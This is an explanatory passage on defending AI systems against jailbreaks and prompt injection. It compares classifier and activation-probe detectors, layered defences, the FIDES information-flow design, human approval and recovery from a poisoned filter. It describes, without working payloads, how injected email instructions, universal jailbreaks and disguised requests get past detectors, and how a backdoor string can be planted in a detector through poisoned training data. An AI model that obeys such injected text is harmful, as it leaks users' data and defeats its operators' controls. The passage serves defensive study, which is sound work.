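| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts refused | 14% | Over 95% |
| Extra refusals of real users' requests | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% |

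The 3,000 hours of human testing and the low refusal rate belong to different systems, so they don't show that one system achieved both.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs, again with human attackers. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Computing use is relative to the first design, which they set at 100.

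| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

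If the first design added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the last one adds less than 1%.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because it depends on very few successful attempts. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable and every attempt had the same chance of success, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

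How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one.

The results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the paid programme attacked the third design with a universal jailbreak that produced answers close to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

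### Tests of probes

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested many kinds of probe. The one they selected averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, a method that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced. The table compares it with a simple probe that averages over the whole input, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classifies the text of each request.

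| Input | Simple probe | Selected probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Short programming requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long programming requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Conversations about security | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
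| Very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe did about as well overall as the language model while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. On short requests, it performed much like the imaginary detector in the mail assistant example, so nearly all its alarms would be false if attacks were as rare as in that example.

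The simple probe would have looked acceptable in a test that used only short requests, but it missed nearly every attack in very long ones. A single overall score would hide this gap. Reporting only the misses would hide false alarms. Another probe missed just 3.94% of the disguised requests but flagged 43.97% of the very long harmless ones.

The disguised requests were a fairly mild test, because another model rewrote each one only once, with no chance to learn from failures. The selected probe still missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

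False alarms are much more common for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes another detector and reports that it flagged 4% of a set of such prompts. One prompt in the set asked how not to "bomb" a school test.

A detector's measured performance may not last either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that routine updates to a model can change a probe's false-positive rate even when the probe still ranks inputs almost as well as before. Checking the ranking missed most of the harmful updates, but re-estimating the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. Operators should therefore re-estimate it after every update.

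### Developers' results and independent ones

Anthropic and Google reported the figures for their own detectors, and both have an interest in good results. Paying outsiders to attack a system makes a test more demanding, but the company still chooses the questions, defines success and decides what to publish. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but don't report what these testers found.

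Kale and Vishwanath found that probes often flag harmless look-alikes, but their finding doesn't fill this gap because it comes from a simulation rather than a commercial product. Tramèr's review better shows what outsiders can contribute. He found reasons to doubt most of the detectors he examined just by comparing their published results with other research.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector without a guarantee may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too resource-intensive for most attackers. The proofs show that some attack exists or that no detector can cover every case, but they don't show that finding a successful attack takes few resources.

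The tests give this argument some support. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final design and found one serious weakness. Getting past a detector can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that when they used two methods of evading the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other.

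However, the effort an attack takes is hard to measure. The one serious weakness in the final design took its finder 30 hours, while the one universal jailbreak against the second design took 100 hours. Experts broke the third design, which shows that skill and automated tools matter too, and good tools can reduce the effort needed for later attacks.

An attacker can also reuse a method that works. If finding it costs c, each success is worth v, and the attacker succeeds n times before the owner repairs the weakness, then the attack pays when

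n × v > c

Suppose it takes 100 hours, at $50 an hour, to find a padding that gets malware past a widely sold attachment filter, and each infected company is worth $100 to the attacker. The attacker breaks even after 50 infections. If the supplier notices and retrains the filter after 20, the attacker loses $3,000, but if 1,000 companies use the filter and nobody notices for a month, the attacker could make a large profit. Doubling the time needed to find the padding would protect these companies less than noticing the first few infections.

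The argument is strongest for cheap detectors and attackers who want many small gains. A detector that adds less than 1% to computing costs and refuses one request in 2,000 can be worthwhile even if it deters few attacks. The argument is weakest when an attacker needs only one success, because someone who expects to make $1 million from one break-in will spend $5,000 to get past the detector.

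## Limiting the damage when a control fails

An attacker who gets a hidden instruction past the mail assistant's detector still needs the assistant to do something harmful. The company can add further controls that might stop the attack, an approach known as *defence in depth*. It can also design the assistant so that a successful attack does little damage.

### Do layers fail independently?

Suppose the company uses three layers: a detector that reads incoming emails, an assistant trained to ignore instructions in them, and a second model that checks what the assistant is about to send. Each layer misses 10% of the attacks it is tested on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. If the layers miss shares m_1, m_2 and m_3 of attacks and fail independently, then

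share of attacks that succeed = m_1 × m_2 × m_3

This gives 0.1%. With 10 attacks a day, about one would succeed every 100 days.

If an attack that passes the first layer has a 50% chance of passing each of the next two, then 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of attacks succeed. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently, and it amounts to one successful attack every four days.

Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal that the layers tend to miss the same attacks. A checking model that misses 10% of all attacks might miss 50% of those that passed the layer before it and 5.6% of the others. The company has to run the same attacks through all the layers and count how many pass every one.

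Researchers can measure the overlap with φ, a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes that is zero when two layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and half of the attacks that pass the first also pass the second, φ is 0.44. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers against jailbreaks, including word filters, a safety classifier and activation probes. φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 in all 15 measurable pairs. If those layers had each missed 10% of attacks, between 37% and 78% of the attacks that passed one layer in a pair would also have passed the other, so the 50% assumption is realistic.

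### What makes layers fail together

Layers can fail together simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a content filter that reduced the success of basic attacks by 78% but of advanced ones by only 42%. Imagine two such layers facing equal numbers of each kind. Each lets through 22% of basic attacks and 58% of advanced ones, or 40% overall, so multiplication predicts that 16% will pass both. The true figure is 19%, even if the layers are completely independent within each group:

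(0.22² + 0.58²) / 2 ≈ 0.19

In the seven-layer test, all but one of the associations disappeared once the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. The remaining one depended on how they labelled the results, and they could not identify its cause.

Similar training is another likely cause of controls failing together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites a newer study of programs written by 12 AI models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. Buying the assistant from one company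 and the checking model from another may therefore help less than it seems to, especially if both learned from much the same internet text.

The nuclear industry requires designs with independent layers of protection, so that one cause can't defeat several layers at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) warns that AI systems have many more possible designs and ways to fail than reactors do, which makes shared causes harder to list in advance.

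Layers should fail together less often if they rely on different evidence, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe and text classifier did. A permission check differs even more, because it doesn't read the email. Wording that fools every model in the system has no effect on a rule that blocks the assistant from sending files outside the company.

Layers with overlapping failures can still be useful. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's tests, the content filter alone reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Also marking which text was data reduced it to 23.4%, and checking the answers as well reduced it to 8.7%. They used fixed attacks on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so the results are weak evidence of how the layers would perform with current models or against adaptive attackers. Each layer can also add false alarms. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless emails will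 together block up to 3%.

### Designs that assume the attack gets through

*Least privilege* means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send any.

David C, in his 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to focus more on limiting the system's actions with code that doesn't depend on a language model, and not to rely only on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the company's files, because the stranger can't.

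He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

A system also needs a safe fallback for when it can't continue. The assistant could save a reply as a draft instead of sending it, or hand the task to an employee. A badly chosen fallback can let an attacker disrupt the system's work even when the attack is detected. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) tested PromptGuard2, a detector that discards everything a tool returned if it finds an injection there. An agent using it completed 60% of its tasks when nobody attacked, but 21% under attack, because the discarded text often contained information the agent needed.

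### FIDES step by step

The privilege rule is difficult for assistants that have to read strangers' emails and then act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a manager on Slack. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward private mail to an outside address.

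1. The planner, a language model that chooses which tools to use, receives the user's request, which counts as trusted. It asks to read three emails.
2. FIDES labels the text of the emails untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a separate, quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
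4. The planner asks to send that second variable to the manager. Ordinary code checks the request against a policy and allows it, because the planner chose the action and the recipient without reading any untrusted text.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The instruction could still make that model write a false or empty summary, which FIDES would deliver to the manager.

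FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive text based on both.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether the emails contain such a request and accept only "yes" or "no". The policy can permit this because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a yes-or-no answer. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. An attacker could still create an unwanted meeting. The planner may also read an email in full, but FIDES then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

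### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. They counted successful injections by hand after finding that the benchmark's automatic count included attacks that had failed. The other columns show tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
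|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stop the attacks with or without the variables. The variables raise the share of tasks the agent completes under these checks from 42% to 50%, averaged across the four settings. An ordinary, unprotected agent completes 84%. Part of the gap comes from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

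Other failures are intentional. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

The zero comes from a single fixed attack but, unlike a detector's score, it depends on correct labels rather than on the attack's wording. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list and must decide which fields a stranger could alter. If it wrongly trusts the subject line, for example, an attacker can put the instruction there.

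### Harder tasks

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change the plan it made at the start. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o. They did not test FIDES.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
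|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2, a detector | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which adjusts tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

DRIFT remained the most useful of the designs that restrict actions, though some of the researchers who tested it had also designed it. The test put designs that rely on people at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation.

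*INFUSE* (2026) reports a worse result for Progent and a CaMeL-style control, both adapted to agents that type operating system commands through a shell. The researchers compared each control with no defence on five models, and the difference was within the margin of error in nine of the ten comparisons. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured this. Permissions are probably especially hard to enforce in a shell, since one tool can do almost anything. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations.

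In both studies, a model trained to resist injections did comparatively well. Li and colleagues found that one of these, Meta SecAlign, completed 55% of tasks, while 9% of attacks succeeded. That attack success rate would be too high for an assistant with access to payments, but training can be combined with permissions.

### Asking a person

Many agents ask for approval before any consequential action. This makes sense for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading.

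Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers have therefore compared designs like FIDES with the wrong alternative. An agent without such protection needs approval for every consequential action, whereas FIDES has to ask only when an action fails the policy check. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed with no approvals at all, using the model o3-mini:

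- 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action
- 35.5% for the same agent with policy checks
- 50.1% for FIDES
- 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, whose planner knows the policy and tries to avoid breaking it

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces interruptions but makes each decision more important. If the user vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction, they remove the protection from everything the agent does with that email.

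Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded, but on AgentDojo they assumed that a person would review and stop any harmful action the policy flagged. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work. A reviewer would struggle to judge a request to "send report.pdf to j.smith@example.com" without knowing that the address came from a stranger's email.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such designs are useful even if people or models still have to decide some cases, because the design can replace a stranger's raw text with a narrow question and a few possible answers. This should make the decision easier for a person and harder for an attacker to influence, though it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

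### Recovering from an attack

Suppose an analyst discovers that version 8 of the attachment filter lets through any malware containing a certain string. The company has to find out what got through, stop the attack and repair the model.

The log should record each file's hash, sender and recipient, along with the filter's version and score. The company can then find every file that contained the string and got past version 8, and disconnect the computers that opened those files. If the log contains only alarms, it won't list any of them.

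The company then checks which training files were new in version 8 and who submitted them. It should quarantine the suspect files instead of deleting them, since investigators may need them to find related ones. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each training file together with its label as soon as it is labelled. Any later change to either one invalidates the signature, so an attacker can poison only new data, and the company can return to an older dataset it knows is sound. A signature doesn't help if the file was poisoned when it arrived or if the labeller was dishonest. Having several people label each file makes dishonest labelling harder.

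Returning to version 7 is the fastest repair, provided the company has kept it and the poisoning started later. Version 7 will be worse at detecting recent malware. If it catches 96% of malicious files instead of 98%, the company will miss 40 a day instead of 20 until it retrains the filter. That is probably better than leaving a backdoor open to somebody who knows the string.

Before releasing version 9, the company should rerun every attack it has previously fixed. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a model can start failing a test again while the test is still in the database, so a stored test is useful only if someone runs it. They also treat finding a failure and repairing it as separate tasks, because a detector may correctly identify an attack for which nobody has an effective fix.

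Raff and colleagues recommend that a person review new data and approve each updated model before release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had no such step and learned directly from what the public sent it.

A company that rents the language model behind its mail assistant can't retrain the model, but it can withdraw the assistant's permissions, delete anything the assistant has stored from suspect emails, and switch to an earlier version of the model if the supplier still offers one. These steps can't recover a document that the assistant has already sent to an attacker.

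### Can containment replace detection?

The case for containment is strongest for agents. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. A policy check can block an attack's effect without recognising the attack.

The expected daily loss is the number of attacks per day, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each successful attack. Detection reduces the share that succeed, and containment reduces the damage. Suppose the mail assistant faces 10 attacks a day, each successful attack costs $10,000, and tighter permissions would reduce that cost to $1,000.

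| | Ordinary permissions | Tighter permissions |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Detector that catches 90% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

In this example, the two measures work equally well alone and much better together. They also complement each other because they rely on different evidence. The figures do not include the tasks that tighter permissions prevent, which were a large share of the total in the tests of FIDES. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most of them cannot support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. For some of these tasks, a detector may be the only protection that leaves the agent useful.

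Containment helps less when the model's answer is itself the product. The attachment filter only decides which files to let through, so removing permissions wouldn't prevent a wrong answer. The company can limit what malware does afterwards, for example by opening attachments on an isolated machine. A firm that sells the filter doesn't control its customers' machines, so it can only try to make the answers right. Attackers can also buy such a filter and study it, as with Cylance's malware detector. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case.

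A hospital can keep its scan-reading model off the internet and prevent it from changing patients' records, but an altered scan could still cause the model to classify a tumour as healthy tissue. Radiologists could check every scan themselves, but the model would save them little work. If they check only the scans that the model marks as suspicious, they will not see the tumour it missed.
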